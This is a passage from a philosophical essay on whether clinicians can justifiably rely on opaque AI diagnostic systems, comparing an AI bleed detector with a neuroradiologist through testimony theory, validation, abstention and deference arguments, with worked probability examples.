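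The listener can't rely on the parrot's claim, because it hasn't made one. If the neuroradiologist tells the physician that there is no bleed, the physician can use that as a premise. With a parrot or an AI system, her premise is only that it produced a certain output, so she needs another premise about how often such outputs are right.

This still leaves the physician with most of what they need. Sparrow and Flenady themselves allow a person to observe a machine's outputs over time, conclude that they track something and form beliefs on that basis, as long as the person takes responsibility. But people are responsible for any inference they make. A walker who sees smoke and infers that there is a fire is responsible for that inference, and nobody has to vouch for the smoke. If vouching requires no more than this, Sparrow and Flenady's conclusion is true but doesn't distinguish machines from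 smoke.

Unlike the walker, who has seen plenty of fires, the physician can't work out the AI system's error rate for herself, so she has to take somebody's word for it. Sparrow and Flenady say that when we think we are relying on a machine, we are usually relying on a person who has vouched for it, and in a hospital they are right.

But that person is vouching for the system's overall accuracy, whereas the neuroradiologist tells the physician that this patient has no bleed. If the hospital used the best system in the Stockholm study, it could tell the physician that about 217 in 218 of the system's "no bleed" outputs are correct, but nobody would have told her whether this patient has a bleed.

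According to Sparrow and Flenady, a wider community decides who is entitled to vouch for a machine. The person needs the respect of their peers and, usually, some way of checking that the machine works. The community can withdraw the entitlement if relying on the machine proves irresponsible. A radiology department that had tested the system on its own patients would qualify, but a colleague who had only seen a demonstration would not.

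### Without Brandom

Many philosophers reject Brandom's account of assertion, so it matters how much of the argument depends on it. Small children are a problem for any account that ties telling to responsibility. Graham points out that they rarely, if ever, give assurances in Moran's sense, yet they tell us where their toys are. If a four-year-old runs in and says that Grandpa has fallen over, the adults have good reason to go and look, though they wouldn't hold the child to account for a mistake. A follower of Brandom could reply that the child is still learning the practice and that adults already treat the child as a member of it. But they would then be conceding that someone can tell us things before being fully answerable for them.

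The main alternative is the philosopher Paul Grice's analysis of telling in terms of the speaker's intentions. In later versions, a speaker tells you something by intending you to think of it, or to think that they believe it, partly because you recognise that intention. This analysis doesn't involve responsibility, but an image classifier has no intentions towards its users, so its output still isn't testimony. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, accepts that AI systems probably lack the communicative intentions that most definitions of testimony require, but proposes modelling them as testifiers because in some situations they function much as human advisers do.

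Language models are a harder case than classifiers. Sparrow and Flenady observe that ChatGPT can report that red things are coloured but cannot stop when a light turns red. They take this as evidence that it lacks the concept of red. This is a poor test of machines in general, because driverless cars, which they also mention, do stop at red lights. Their argument therefore has to rest on their further claim that ChatGPT could not be held responsible for failing to stop.

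Grice's account also implies that a classifier doesn't testify, so that claim doesn't depend on Brandom's account. But without Brandom's account, there is no longer support for the claim that a classifier's outputs justify nothing until somebody vouches for them. If reliability is what matters, a physician with good evidence that a system is accurate has a good reason to believe its output. In practice she will get that evidence from other people, but only because she has no other way to get it.

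### Between instrument and expert

Ori Freiman, a philosopher of technology, objects that theories of testimony are anthropocentric because they assume that only humans can be speakers. According to Weng Hong's *How is "AI testimony" possible?* (2026), Freiman places AI testimony between human speech and the readings of mechanical scales, and calls it "quasi-testimony". In a 2020 chapter, Freiman and Boaz Miller listed several differences between quasi-testimony and human testimony: machines kept to scripts and narrow contexts, made different kinds of mistakes from people, and lacked moral worth. Language models no longer follow scripts, but the other differences remain. Weng Hong considers the middle category unnecessary and would count AI testimony as full testimony.

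A new name for AI outputs doesn't settle much about blame unless we also say what the hearer can demand and from whom. The name may also mislead. The philosopher Boisseau, in *Experts in paper, carbon and silicon*, complains that people unscrupulously present AI systems as capable of "making decisions" or "issuing diagnoses". A physician who thinks the system has issued a diagnosis may assume that it has considered her patient's case, when it has only processed an image.

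Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, also proposes a new category, reached by elimination. Duede accepts that scientists can be justified in relying on deep learning, the technique behind most image classifiers, and asks what could justify them. One candidate is the justification we have for relying on physical instruments. A mercury thermometer works because mercury expands when heated, whether or not anyone knows why. Duede argues that a trained network has no such law of nature behind it, because its output is just a mathematical function of its input.

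Other instruments, such as computer simulations, depend on theory, and we trust them because their designers can justify the equations and the methods of solving them. Nobody can state the principles that a trained network applies, let alone justify them.

We trust experts because we think they have good reasons. Duede cites Hardwig's requirement that a chain of appeals to authority end "with someone who possesses the necessary evidence". Even if a network has reasons for its output, nobody can examine them, so the chain doesn't end as Hardwig requires.

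The comparison with physical instruments can hold up better than Duede allows. In the headache case, X-rays pass through the patient's head, detectors record them and the network processes the result, so blood in the head helps cause the output. Duede is more convincing about the difficulty of knowing when a network will work. People can test a thermometer and learn the conditions in which it works, because mercury behaves the same way everywhere. But networks that perform equally well in testing can behave very differently in use, and cases that look rare in the test data may be more common in practice. Good results in Stockholm might not carry over to a different scanner, or to patients with metal clips from earlier brain surgery.

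Duede concludes that a good track record alone cannot justify relying on a network, but Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, defends the philosopher Baron's claim that a sound inductive basis is enough for trusting an AI system that nobody can explain. *Of Opaque Oracles* similarly argues that scientists can rely on AlphaFold2, which predicts protein structures, without trusting anyone to understand everything it has learned.

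*Expertise, opacity, and trust in AI systems* (Boisseau 2026) criticises arguments that treat experts and AI systems alike as "black boxes" that a layperson can trust equally blindly. There is good reason to resist this view even for experts. Hardwig's layperson does not trust blindly, and the neuroradiologist is opaque only to people without his training, since another neuroradiologist could look at the same scan and argue with him about it.

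Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, reject Boisseau's objections. They reply that the analogy was meant to show that AI can be a source of epistemic authority and trust, not that AI is an expert. They suggest that AI is a new kind of case, in which something can be both a scientific instrument and an expert.

Their reply is convincing about authority. If a system misses fewer bleeds than the physician would, it is a better authority than she is on whether a patient has a bleed, however it gets its results. The reply is less convincing about trust in the fuller sense, which includes holding the source answerable.

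### Judging the user of a reading

The two-word output of an image classifier is better described as a reading than as testimony. That alone doesn't make relying on it worse than relying on a colleague, and a physician isn't at fault merely because she doesn't know how the classifier works. Doctors used thermometers responsibly long before most of them could have explained the physics, and few could now describe the chemistry of every blood test they order.

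She does have other duties, and they correspond fairly closely to the ones she has when she phones the neuroradiologist.

| Duty | Colleague's opinion | AI reading |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a suitable source | Check who is speaking and what he specialises in | Check that the hospital approved the system for ruling out bleeds |
| Supply what the source needs | Tell him the relevant history | Make sure it is the right patient's scan, and a clear one |
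| Interpret the answer | Find out whether he took the history into account | Combine the reading with this patient's risk |
| Respond to warning signs | Query any hesitation or detail that doesn't fit | Query error messages and results that don't fit |
| Follow up a mistake | Ask him to explain his verdict | Report it to whoever approved the system |

Interpretation changes the most. A doctor who gets a negative result from an assay should consider how likely the disease was before the test. In the Stockholm study, about 4.5% of the scans showed a bleed, and the best system's "no bleed" was wrong about once in 218 times. Suppose that the physician's patient collapsed when the headache began, and that this and the rest of the history put the risk of a bleed at 20%. If the system still misses 9.7% of bleeds and still calls 99% of clear scans clear, the chance of a bleed after a "no bleed" output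 is:

(0.20 × 0.097) / (0.20 × 0.097 + 0.80 × 0.99) ≈ 0.024

That is about 1 in 42, roughly five times the 1 in 218 figure. A system that receives only the image cannot allow for this. A neuroradiologist who has heard about the collapse can look harder at the places where blood is easy to miss, or say he would want another test before sending the patient home. If the physician forgot to mention the collapse to him, she has to make the same adjustment to his verdict as to the machine's.

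So it matters whether she classifies the output correctly. If she treats it as the opinion of someone who has considered the patient, she will probably skip the adjustment, and she can fairly be blamed for that if her training covered it.

Duede's point about limits affects the physician less than it affects the hospital. A nurse should know not to take the oral temperature of a patient who has just drunk hot tea, but the physician can't tell from the screen that the system performs badly on scans with metal clips. If the instructions exclude those scans and she uses the system on one anyway, she is as careless as a nurse who ignores the tea. If nobody has discovered the problem, she has done nothing wrong.

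Other duties stay the same whether we call the output testimony or an instrument reading. A default entitlement like Burge's covers what people tell us and might not extend to instrument readings, but a professional needs specific grounds for relying on either. She also still has to decide for herself whether the patient can go home.

Suppose the patient comes back with a second haemorrhage, and the senior doctor wants to know what went wrong. In the colleague version, the physician can refer the senior doctor to the neuroradiologist, who has to explain how he read this scan and whether he was rushed. In the AI version, she can refer the senior doctor to the people who approved the system. They may reply, correctly, that they told her it would miss about one bleed in ten. She then has to explain why that miss rate was acceptable for a patient who had collapsed, unless the hospital had already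 decided that it was.

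## Can testing and certification justify reliance on an opaque system as they do on a specialist?

The people who approved the system can justify their decision to the senior doctor only with evidence that it works, because nobody can tell them how it works. Similarly, the managers who hired the neuroradiologist can't read scans, so they relied on his training, licence and reputation. If testing and certification can provide comparable evidence that an opaque system works, relying on it can be as reasonable as relying on him.

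### Experts as a blueprint

Ross thinks they can. Ross argues that people who demand transparency from AI mostly want a sign that it is trustworthy, and that transparency isn't the only possible sign. Patients trust doctors without following their reasoning, so Ross offers the way people defer to experts as a "blueprint" for using opaque AI where people could come to harm.

Ross adapts Hardwig's description of the layperson, who can neither do the expert's reasoning nor assess it, into three conditions for using an opaque system:

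1. Neither people nor transparent models have done the task on the scale planned for the system.
2. No transparent model could do the task in practice.
3. Nobody can explain the system well enough in the time the task allows, and the reason is genuine inability, not unwillingness to spend the money.

These conditions are stricter than they look. Neuroradiologists have read emergency head scans for decades, so a hospital with one on call all night would seem to fail the first condition. A hospital where scans wait until morning might meet it, since Ross has in mind urgent tasks that need more hours of work than people can supply. Ross accepts that many current uses of opaque AI would fail. But taken literally, the condition would also rule out a system that missed half as many bleeds as the neuroradiologist, just because a human already does the work. Ross's later guidelines avoid this result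 because they depend on whether a transparent process, human or artificial, could do the task equally well. They also require the benefits of success to outweigh both the harm of failure and the harm of not doing the task at all.

Someone also has to decide which systems count as experts. For people, professional bodies do this, and they can withdraw that status, as when a doctor loses a licence. Ross mentions several organisations that write standards for AI, but leaves open what successful certification would look like. Because opaque AI has a short history, Ross tentatively suggests measuring a network's history in epochs, or passes through its training data, instead of years. This wouldn't help much. Medical credentials became trustworthy over time because people noticed when badly trained doctors harmed patients, and examiners raised their standards. Training a network for more epochs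 doesn't show anyone whether its certification is reliable.

Ross also compares a layperson with an expert, but the physician isn't a layperson about head scans. She could find a large bleed herself, so Hardwig's argument gives her no reason to defer on that. She is close to a layperson about software, though. Being able to recognize blood on a scan doesn't help her judge whether a validation study included the right patients, and she doesn't have time to run such a study herself. Ross's comparison therefore works when the question is whether the system is reliable enough to depend on, but less well when it is whether a particular output is right. A physician who sees a large bleed on the scan can't excuse herself by saying that the hospital approved the system, whereas a patient who is told the scan is clear has no duty to look at it.

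### Reliability without transparency

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, give a fuller account of how evidence about an opaque system can justify believing its results. Their account, computational reliabilism, comes from earlier work by Durán and Nico Formanek on computer simulations. On this account, if an algorithm produces trustworthy results most of the time, people are justified in believing its next result. Their example is "dose-AI", an imaginary system that calculates chemotherapy doses. Medical staff can believe a given dose is right because a reliable system calculated it, even if nobody can follow the calculation.

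The formal version compares two probabilities. The next results from a reliable system are more likely to be trustworthy than the next results from an unreliable one that happened to get its first results right. Hardly anyone would deny this, so the account depends on telling the two kinds of system apart. Durán and Jongsma list four indicators:

- verification and validation, which compare the system's results with known solutions and with experimental data
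- robustness analysis, which checks whether a result reflects something real or is an artefact of the model
- a history of successful and unsuccessful uses
- the judgement of experts in the field

Validating the bleed detector would mean running it on scans where doctors have established whether there is a bleed. A robustness test might involve tilting the images slightly and checking whether the verdicts change.

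Durán and Jongsma don't think explaining the algorithm would be a better approach. If someone uses a simpler model to explain the algorithm, it still has to be shown that the model represents the algorithm correctly. They do allow that transparency might be a further indicator.

The indicators of a system's reliability can differ from place to place. Durán and Jongsma say that Watson for Oncology, a system that recommended cancer treatments, was not equally reliable at Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York and at Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen. A hospital therefore can't assume that another hospital's validation applies to it. In a later chapter, Durán adds that it is hard to establish an algorithm's scientific merits by checking its fit with existing knowledge or empirical data, partly because the algorithm is opaque.

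Blame also depends on who has the evidence. If a physician used an extremely reliable system that nobody had tested, she would usually be right, but she would have had no reason to expect that, and her colleagues could fairly call her reckless. In *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, Schmidt and Blatt (2026) revise computational reliabilism to account for this. They argue that anyone who means to act on a system's results must themselves have a justification, and that this usually requires an institution to divide up the work. In a hospital, the radiology department can study the test results, and the physician can know that it did so. She then has a reason of her own, though a second-hand one, like her reason for believing the neuroradiologist.

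Even a justified belief in the result doesn't settle what to do. Durán and Jongsma describe an algorithm that detects a raised risk of sepsis, a dangerous infection, in a premature baby. Doctors can all believe the algorithm and want to keep the baby safe, yet some would give antibiotics at once while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. The same disagreement could follow a warning from an infection specialist, so this limit on what reliability can justify applies to colleagues as well.

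### Validation and the patient's choice

*On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine* (Holm 2023) describes two views of when a clinician is justified in using an opaque system's output. On the Validation View, she is justified if the system has passed the established tests of safety and reliability for drugs and devices. On the Explanation View, she must also have an explanation of why the system produced that output.

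Supporters of the Validation View point out that doctors prescribe drugs whose mechanisms nobody understands, because randomised trials have shown the drugs work. Holm replies that evidence-based medicine involves more than accurate predictions. Doctors are supposed to combine the evidence with their own expertise and the patient's values, and help patients make informed choices. Holm borrows an example from Bjerring and Busch, in which an opaque system ranks treatments for a woman with breast cancer and recommends removing both breasts. Her doctor can tell her that the system is very accurate, but can't tell her why it ranks this operation above the alternatives. Holm thinks the woman can't properly share in the decision without that information.

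Validation may be enough in the headache case, and Holm doesn't claim that it never is. The output there answers a single factual question. A patient deciding whether to have a lumbar puncture after a clear scan needs to know how likely a bleed still is and what the puncture involves. Validation gives him the likelihood, and an account of the network's layers would add nothing useful to him. A ranking of cancer treatments is different because it depends on what counts as a good result. A system might rank treatments by how long patients live, while a patient might care more about avoiding suffering. She would then have reason to question the ranking, just as she would have reason to question a surgeon who recommended an operation without explaining why.

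The comparison with drugs also sets a higher standard than many validation studies meet. Some researchers Holm quotes want evidence from diverse populations that patients do better when doctors use the system. The Stockholm study counted how many bleeds each system found, but a system can find more bleeds without saving more patients. Unlike a drug, software can also change from one year to the next.

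### Someone to trust

Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, argues that reliability is not enough, at least in science. Since scientists can't check everything their colleagues do, many philosophers conclude that they have to trust each other, not merely rely on each other. Koskinen calls this the necessary trust view. It allows scientists to use instruments they don't understand, as long as somebody understands them and answers for them, just as people who cross a bridge trust its engineers.

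Koskinen argues that scientists who use opaque AI may have nobody to trust. The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process "essentially" opaque to people if human limitations make it impossible for them to know everything relevant about it. If a network is opaque in this way even to its developers, nobody can take fully informed responsibility for how it works. Koskinen thinks Durán and Formanek accurately describe how scientists use such systems, but that their indicators of reliability don't solve this problem. This is worrying partly because instruments can have value judgements built into them. For example, a bleed detector has to balance missed bleeds against false alarms, and its developers may not be able to say how it did so for a particular doubtful scan.

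Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, replies that people can take responsibility for a system without fully understanding its insides, as long as they can design, monitor and control it so that it follows accepted procedures and is reliable. Peters argues that parents can be liable for damage done by a three-year-old whose brain they don't understand. Researchers also don't fully understand their own minds, so on Koskinen's standard nobody could take responsibility for any researcher's conclusions. Peters also warns that the standard would let developers deny responsibility for their products by pointing out how opaque they are.

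The argument about parents is weak, because knowing who will pay for the window gives the neighbours no reason to expect the child not to break it. The argument about researchers is better, because it also applies to the neuroradiologist. He can't observe the processes in his own brain that make one faint line look like calcium and another like blood, yet the physician relies on him.

Koskinen answered that developers can be morally and legally responsible for building tools that they can't take informed epistemic responsibility for, and that scientists, unlike AI systems, can publicly supply whatever others need to check a conclusion. In *Living with Uncertainty* (2024), Peters responds with the example of a neuroradiologist who supports a diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease by pointing to plaques on the scan, describing her training on thousands of other scans and citing her record of accuracy.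 The last two are facts about her history, and a hospital can have similar facts about a machine. But Peters doesn't think accuracy is enough, and says developers must also have experts validate the system, involve scientists in its design, keep monitoring it and provide explanations that are faithful enough to how it works. A detector that outputs only two words would fail the last requirement.

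Jakob Ortmann asks for less in *Of Opaque Oracles*. He thinks scientists can rely on an opaque network if empirical tests have convincingly shown it to be reliable in the relevant context, and if they can trust the researchers who did the testing. His example, AlphaFold2, suits the argument because its field has unusually good tests. *Protein modeling in the AlphaFold era* (2023) describes CASP, a competition held every two years since 1994, in which research groups predict protein structures without seeing the answers and then compare their predictions with experimental results. On Ortmann's view, there are still accountable people to trust, and they need to understand the test they designed but don't have to explain the network.

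Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, object that although reliability may be enough for knowledge, science also aims at understanding. When a scientist depends on a human expert, somebody in the community still understands the result. This may be a good reason for scientists not to hand their work to machines, but the physician isn't trying to add to human understanding of haemorrhages. Heidari and Mohseni accept that doctors may use treatments that have passed clinical trials before anyone fully understands them, and give lithium as an example.

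*The Epistemic Cost of Opacity* raises the worry that opacity undermines doctors' knowledge when the stakes are high, even though the systems are often very reliable. But the physician can act reasonably without knowing that there is no bleed. A careful doctor who sends a patient home after a clear scan accepts a small risk of being wrong, whether a specialist or an AI system read the scan.

Ortmann's position therefore seems to fit the physician best, provided that the qualification "in the relevant context" is applied strictly. A hospital can trust the people who tested a system without knowing whether their tests covered patients like its own.

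### What each kind of evidence supports

The hospital needs to answer roughly the same questions about the neuroradiologist and the system, but it has different evidence for each.

| Question | Specialist | System |
|---|---|---|
| Can the source do this task? | Supervised training and examinations | Validation studies on scans with known answers |
| Who has authorised it? | A licensing board, which can withdraw the licence | A regulator and the hospital, for a stated use |
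| How has it done recently? | Reputation among colleagues and reviews of past readings | Monitoring of results since installation |
| Is it still the source that people assessed? | The same person, whose skills usually change slowly | Version history |
| Which cases are hard for it? | Long experience of how radiologists make mistakes | Published exclusions and known failures |

The evidence of accuracy can easily be better for the system than for the specialist. A licence shows that the neuroradiologist met a standard, but not how many bleeds he misses, and his reputation may depend on his manner. The Stockholm researchers ran the same scans through three systems and counted the misses. A physician who has read that study knows more about the error rates of those products than she is ever likely to know about the neuroradiologist's.

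The neuroradiologist's exam results, though, are evidence of more than how well he reads the scans in the exam. His examiners showed him a limited number, but generations of trainees have shown that someone who reads those well can usually cope with a different scanner and will notice if an image is upside down. He has also trained alongside other radiologists, who know from their own work which scans he will find difficult. A network's good results on test scans don't support the same assumptions, because it can fail in ways that no radiologist would.

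Koskinen gives an example from outside medicine. Tom Brown and colleagues designed a small, round, psychedelic-looking patch that anyone can print and place in a scene. Image classifiers then label a photograph of the scene as a toaster, whatever else is in it. The patch shows that a classifier can perform well on ordinary pictures and still have a weakness that nobody would think to look for in a person. Because Brown and colleagues designed the patch to cause this error, it doesn't show how often networks fail by accident.

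Updates pose a different problem. If a supplier changes the software without telling the hospital, the validation study and the monitoring results describe a product the hospital no longer uses. Monitoring might take a long time to reveal the change. Suppose an update reduces the share of bleeds the system detects from 95% to 85%. Among the next 100 patients with a bleed, it would miss about 15 instead of 5. At the rate in the Stockholm study, the hospital would have to scan about 2,200 people to see those 100 bleeds and find out what happened to the people it sent home.

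Software is also easier to retest. The hospital can keep a set of old scans with known answers and run every new version on them before anyone uses it. It can't easily do that with a neuroradiologist who comes back from six months' leave a little out of practice. So a hospital that lets updates arrive unannounced gives up one of the main advantages a machine has over a colleague, and a physician who doesn't know about an update can hardly be blamed for it.

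### Declining to answer

All this evidence concerns how a system performs over many cases, but the physician has to decide whether to rely on it for one patient. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (2026) finds a similar gap in research on decision aids, which mainly explains how people come to trust a system and offers little guidance on how to judge whether a specific recommendation deserves that trust. A human specialist often helps the physician by saying when he can't judge a case. For example, he might ask her to repeat a scan because the patient moved.

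Suppose that 10% of the patients scanned have a bleed. The specialist detects 90% of bleeds and correctly clears 90% of patients without one. The AI system detects 95% and also clears 90%. After a "no bleed" from the specialist, the remaining risk is:

(0.10 × 0.10) / (0.10 × 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.90) ≈ 1.2%

The same calculation for the system, which misses only 5% of bleeds, gives 0.6%. On these figures, the physician should prefer the machine.

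Now suppose one scan in ten is outside the source's competence, perhaps because the patient moved or has metal in the head. Bleeds are as common among these patients as among the others. Any verdict on such a scan is worthless, because it is "no bleed" 90% of the time whether or not the patient has a bleed. The specialist recognises most of these scans and gives no verdict on 80% of them, while the system gives a verdict on all of them.

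Out of 10,000 patients, 9,000 have scans within the source's competence, and 900 of those have a bleed. The system misses 45 of these bleeds and correctly clears 7,290 patients. It also outputs "no bleed" for 900 of the 1,000 patients whose scans it can't assess, and 90 of those 900 do have a bleed. In total, 135 of its 8,235 "no bleed" verdicts are wrong. The table also gives results for the specialist and for a version of the system that also declines 80% of the scans it can't assess.

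| | Specialist | AI system | AI system that declines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scans declined | 800 | 0 | 800 |
| "No bleed" verdicts | 7,560 | 8,235 | 7,515 |
| Wrong "no bleed" verdicts | 108 | 135 | 63 |
| Risk remaining after "no bleed" | 1.4% | 1.6% | 0.8% |

The system is still better than the specialist at reading the scans that both can read, but its "no bleed" is now less safe to rely on than his. It would only have to decline about 23% of the scans it can't assess to match him, and it would be safer than him if it declined as often as he does. A specialist who never admitted to being unsure would do worst of all, with a remaining risk of 2.2%.

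The 800 patients for whom the system declines to give a verdict still need another scan, another reader or a lumbar puncture, and 80 of them have an undetected bleed. But the physician at least knows to keep looking.

Validation studies can hide this problem if the researchers leave out scans with movement or metal. They would correctly report that the system detects 95% of bleeds, but in this hospital it would detect 86.5%. If such scans made up less than about 7% of the total, the system would still be safer than the specialist, even though it never declines.

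A second system might not solve the problem either. Ross suggests there may be no better sign of trustworthiness than agreement between several opaque models with different designs and training data. Suppose two systems, each as accurate as the one in the example, make unrelated mistakes on the scans they can read. If they could read every scan, the remaining risk after both reported "no bleed" would be about 0.03%. But if both fail on the same tenth of scans, and always give the same result on them, the risk is 1.2%. Different designs don't guarantee different weaknesses, since Brown's patch worked on several types of classifier. Human readers can share weaknesses too, but a fault in a widely used product can affect every hospital that uses it on the same night.

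Developers can make a system decline to assess a scan, for instance by withholding its verdict when its confidence score is below a set level. This works only if the score is low for scans the system can't assess. *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance* reports failures in both the predictions and the confidence of two protein-structure models tested on deliberately altered sequences. A hospital can also screen out some scans itself by telling radiographers to send any with movement or metal straight to a person.

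Before asking how accurate a source is, a careful professional should find out which cases it can't judge and what happens to them. She seldom has to ask a neuroradiologist this, because his "no bleed" normally implies that he could see well enough to tell; if he couldn't, he would have said so. The same output from an AI system implies this only if someone has made sure that the system, or the people running it, will withhold a verdict when it can't assess the scan. If nobody at the hospital can tell her whether anyone has, she should ask a radiologist to read any scan that looks unusual, however high the system's accuracy figure is.

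## Should the advice replace the professional's own judgement or be weighed against it?

In the original case, the physician has not read the scan herself, so she has only a suspicion to set against the verdict of "no bleed". Suppose instead that she looks at the images first and thinks she sees a thin line of blood in a fold of the brain. Then the neuroradiologist or the AI system reports "no bleed", and she has to decide whether to give her own reading any weight.

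### Replacing one's own reasons

On the view called preemption, the advice replaces the professional's own judgement. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski took the idea from Joseph Raz, who developed it for legal and political authority. In one of Raz's examples, two people take a dispute to an arbitrator, who considers the reasons on each side. The two people then act on the ruling instead of going over those reasons again, which would defeat the purpose of asking. Zagzebski extended this to belief, arguing that if someone recognises an authority on a question, the authority's belief replaces that person's own reasons.

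The main argument for preemption is that if an authority is reliably right more often than you are, your best chance of being right is to believe the authority every time (Lange 2025, *Epistemic Deference to AI*). Partial deference, such as weighing your own evidence against the verdict, risks making you less accurate. Suppose the physician reads 80% of difficult scans correctly, the neuroradiologist reads 90% correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. She will be right 90% of the time if she always believes him, but only 85% of the time if she keeps her own view in a random half of their disagreements.

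Under preemption, the physician still needs evidence that the neuroradiologist is an authority. *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* (2025) describes a tension between using such evidence and believing someone on their authority. A preemptionist can ease the tension by saying that the advice replaces only her reasons about the scan. If the neuroradiologist says "her" about a male patient, the physician can still doubt him, because the slip is evidence that he may have the wrong images open. But she has to disregard the thin white line, because it is evidence about the scan itself.

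Some preemptionists may also want an exception for clear mistakes, which Raz distinguished from large ones. If someone adds up thirty numbers, only one of which has a decimal fraction, and gets a whole number, the total is clearly wrong, though perhaps by very little. But finding an error of several thousand might require rechecking every step. With this exception, the physician could reject "no bleed" when the scan shows an obvious haemorrhage, but not when it shows only a faint line.

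### Weighing the advice

Jennifer Lackey, Christoph Jäger and Katherine Dormandy defend different forms of the total evidence view, which holds that a person should give the authority's verdict heavy weight but consider it together with their other reasons. Lackey worries about people whose communities have taught them to trust the wrong authorities. If they have to discard their own reasons, they have little basis for questioning those authorities. Jäger and Dormandy object to separating people's beliefs from the reasons they had for them.

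A preemptionist can reply that weighing counts the same evidence twice. The neuroradiologist has presumably seen the white line and allowed for it, so the physician shouldn't add it again. Jäger answers with a case where the two agree. If the physician believes something for a certain reason, and then learns that an expert believes it partly for the same reason, the expert's belief is a further fact that can add support even though the reason isn't new.

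### What a disagreement shows

Suppose a physician and an adviser both read 1,000 doubtful scans, half of which show a bleed. The physician reads 80% correctly and the adviser 90%, and each is as likely to miss a bleed as to see one that isn't there. Their errors are independent, so the adviser is no more likely to misread the scans the physician misreads than the rest. Both are right on 720 scans (0.8 × 0.9 × 1,000) and both are wrong on 20. Only the adviser is right on another 180, and only the physician is right on the remaining 80.

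A third reader, who is also right 90% of the time and makes independent errors, then looks at the scans on which they disagree.

| Situation | Scans | Adviser right |
|---|---|---|
| Physician and adviser agree | 740 | 720 (97%) |
| Physician and adviser disagree | 260 | 180 (69%) |
| They disagree, and the third reader backs the adviser | 170 | 162 (95%) |
| They disagree, and the third reader backs the physician | 90 | 18 (20%) |

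With only two opinions, the track-record argument is correct about what to believe. A physician who always adopts the adviser's verdict is right about 900 scans. One who weighs the two opinions properly gives the same answers and is also right about 900, because when the two disagree the adviser is still more likely to be right (69% against 31%).

But the physician who weighs the advice knows more about which answers to worry about. One who preempts should be 90% confident in every verdict, while one who weighs should be 97% confident in some and 69% in others. She can therefore pick out the 260 scans that most need another reader. If she gets another reader for each of these and goes with the majority, she will be right about 954 scans instead of 900. A preemptionist could also tell her to seek help when she disagrees with the adviser, but that would let her own reading count as evidence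 after all.

The two approaches can also give different answers if she has unusually good grounds for confidence. Suppose she thinks she sees a large bleed, and she is right about findings like that 99% of the time, while the adviser is still right 90% of the time. If they disagree, the chance that she is right is:

(0.99 × 0.10) / (0.99 × 0.10 + 0.01 × 0.90) ≈ 0.92

She should then believe her own reading. This works only if her confidence is a good guide to her accuracy. A physician who feels as certain about the scans she gets wrong as about those she gets right would do better to let the advice replace her own judgement.

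These sums don't depend on whether the adviser is a person. A neuroradiologist and an AI system that are equally accurate and make the same pattern of mistakes would each be right in 69% of their disagreements with the physician. A different pattern would change that figure. Suppose some findings mislead both the physician and the adviser, so that both are wrong about 60 scans instead of 20, while each is as accurate overall as before. They now disagree about only 180 scans, and the adviser is right about 78% of those. When they agree, they are right 93% of the time instead of 97%. In the extreme case, the physician misreads every scan that the adviser misreads. Any disagreement then means that she is wrong, so her reading adds nothing and she may as well preempt.

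A third reader's support is also weaker evidence if the reader shares the adviser's mistakes. If this reader is still right 90% of the time but repeats 55% of the adviser's errors, their support raises the probability that the adviser is right from 69% to only about 80%, instead of 95%.

It isn't obvious whether a doctor's mistakes overlap more with another doctor's or with an AI system's. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma argue in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (2026) that a clinician and an AI system count as independent sources if they track different indicators. But a system that learned from radiologists' readings may have learned some of their errors, and a hospital would have to check whether it has.

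### Can a machine be an authority?

In the sums, the system counts as an authority if it is more accurate than the physician. The philosopher Rico Hauswald defends the idea that AI systems can be epistemic authorities. Lange explains that on functional accounts like Hauswald's, an authority must be better placed to provide reliable knowledge, whereas rival accounts also require it to have beliefs and be able to communicate reasons. Lange sides with Hauswald, arguing that the rival accounts must be wrong because some AI systems plainly serve as authorities already. Bell thinks attempts to revise concepts to suit AI, including Hauswald's, do little to answer the important questions. Mizrahi (2025) also replies to Hauswald, arguing in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs* that language models can't be epistemic authorities if they can't take responsibility.

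Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (*Experts or Authorities?*, 2024) argue that accuracy doesn't make an AI system an expert. They draw on virtue epistemology, which explains knowledge through people's intellectual abilities and character. They say expertise requires a relation to understanding that AI systems don't have, and abilities that they don't show. They therefore reject the claim that people must rely on a system just because it is highly accurate. But they argue that if a person successfully makes a system part of their own thinking, the two form a hybrid agent that can be both an expert and an authority. According to a summary by the University of Zurich's biomedical ethics institute (IBME, *New Publication*), AI itself can have only weak authority, and only in certain contexts.

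They may well be right about expertise, but Jäger defines authority relative to a goal, and the physician's goal is to find out whether there is a bleed, not to understand why a scan is clear. The idea of a hybrid is more useful here, because a radiology department that knows where its system fails is a better adviser than the system alone. A physician doesn't become part of that department just by reading the system's output.

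### Deference with exceptions

Andreas Wolkenstein, who writes on medical ethics, suggests that people may distrust medical black boxes because they fear preemption, the view that an algorithm's diagnosis should replace everything else they believe about their illness. They may feel obliged to accept this if they keep hearing that algorithms are better than doctors. Wolkenstein admits he has no empirical evidence for this explanation. If the preemption view is false, nobody has to give up their other beliefs, so the distrust seems unjustified. But the arguments against preemption also support keeping some safeguards, so a degree of mistrust is healthy.

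How much weight the advice should get depends partly on what the person already thinks. Someone with no opinion has nothing to replace, so accepting a well-tested system's verdict is like accepting any other authority's. Someone who already agrees with the system can count its verdict as further support, and someone who disagrees has to compare the evidence for the system's reliability with the evidence for their own. Wolkenstein also asks for more caution when more is at stake, but the safeguard could be another algorithm instead of a human. The arithmetic supports this as long as the second algorithm doesn't share the first one's mistakes.

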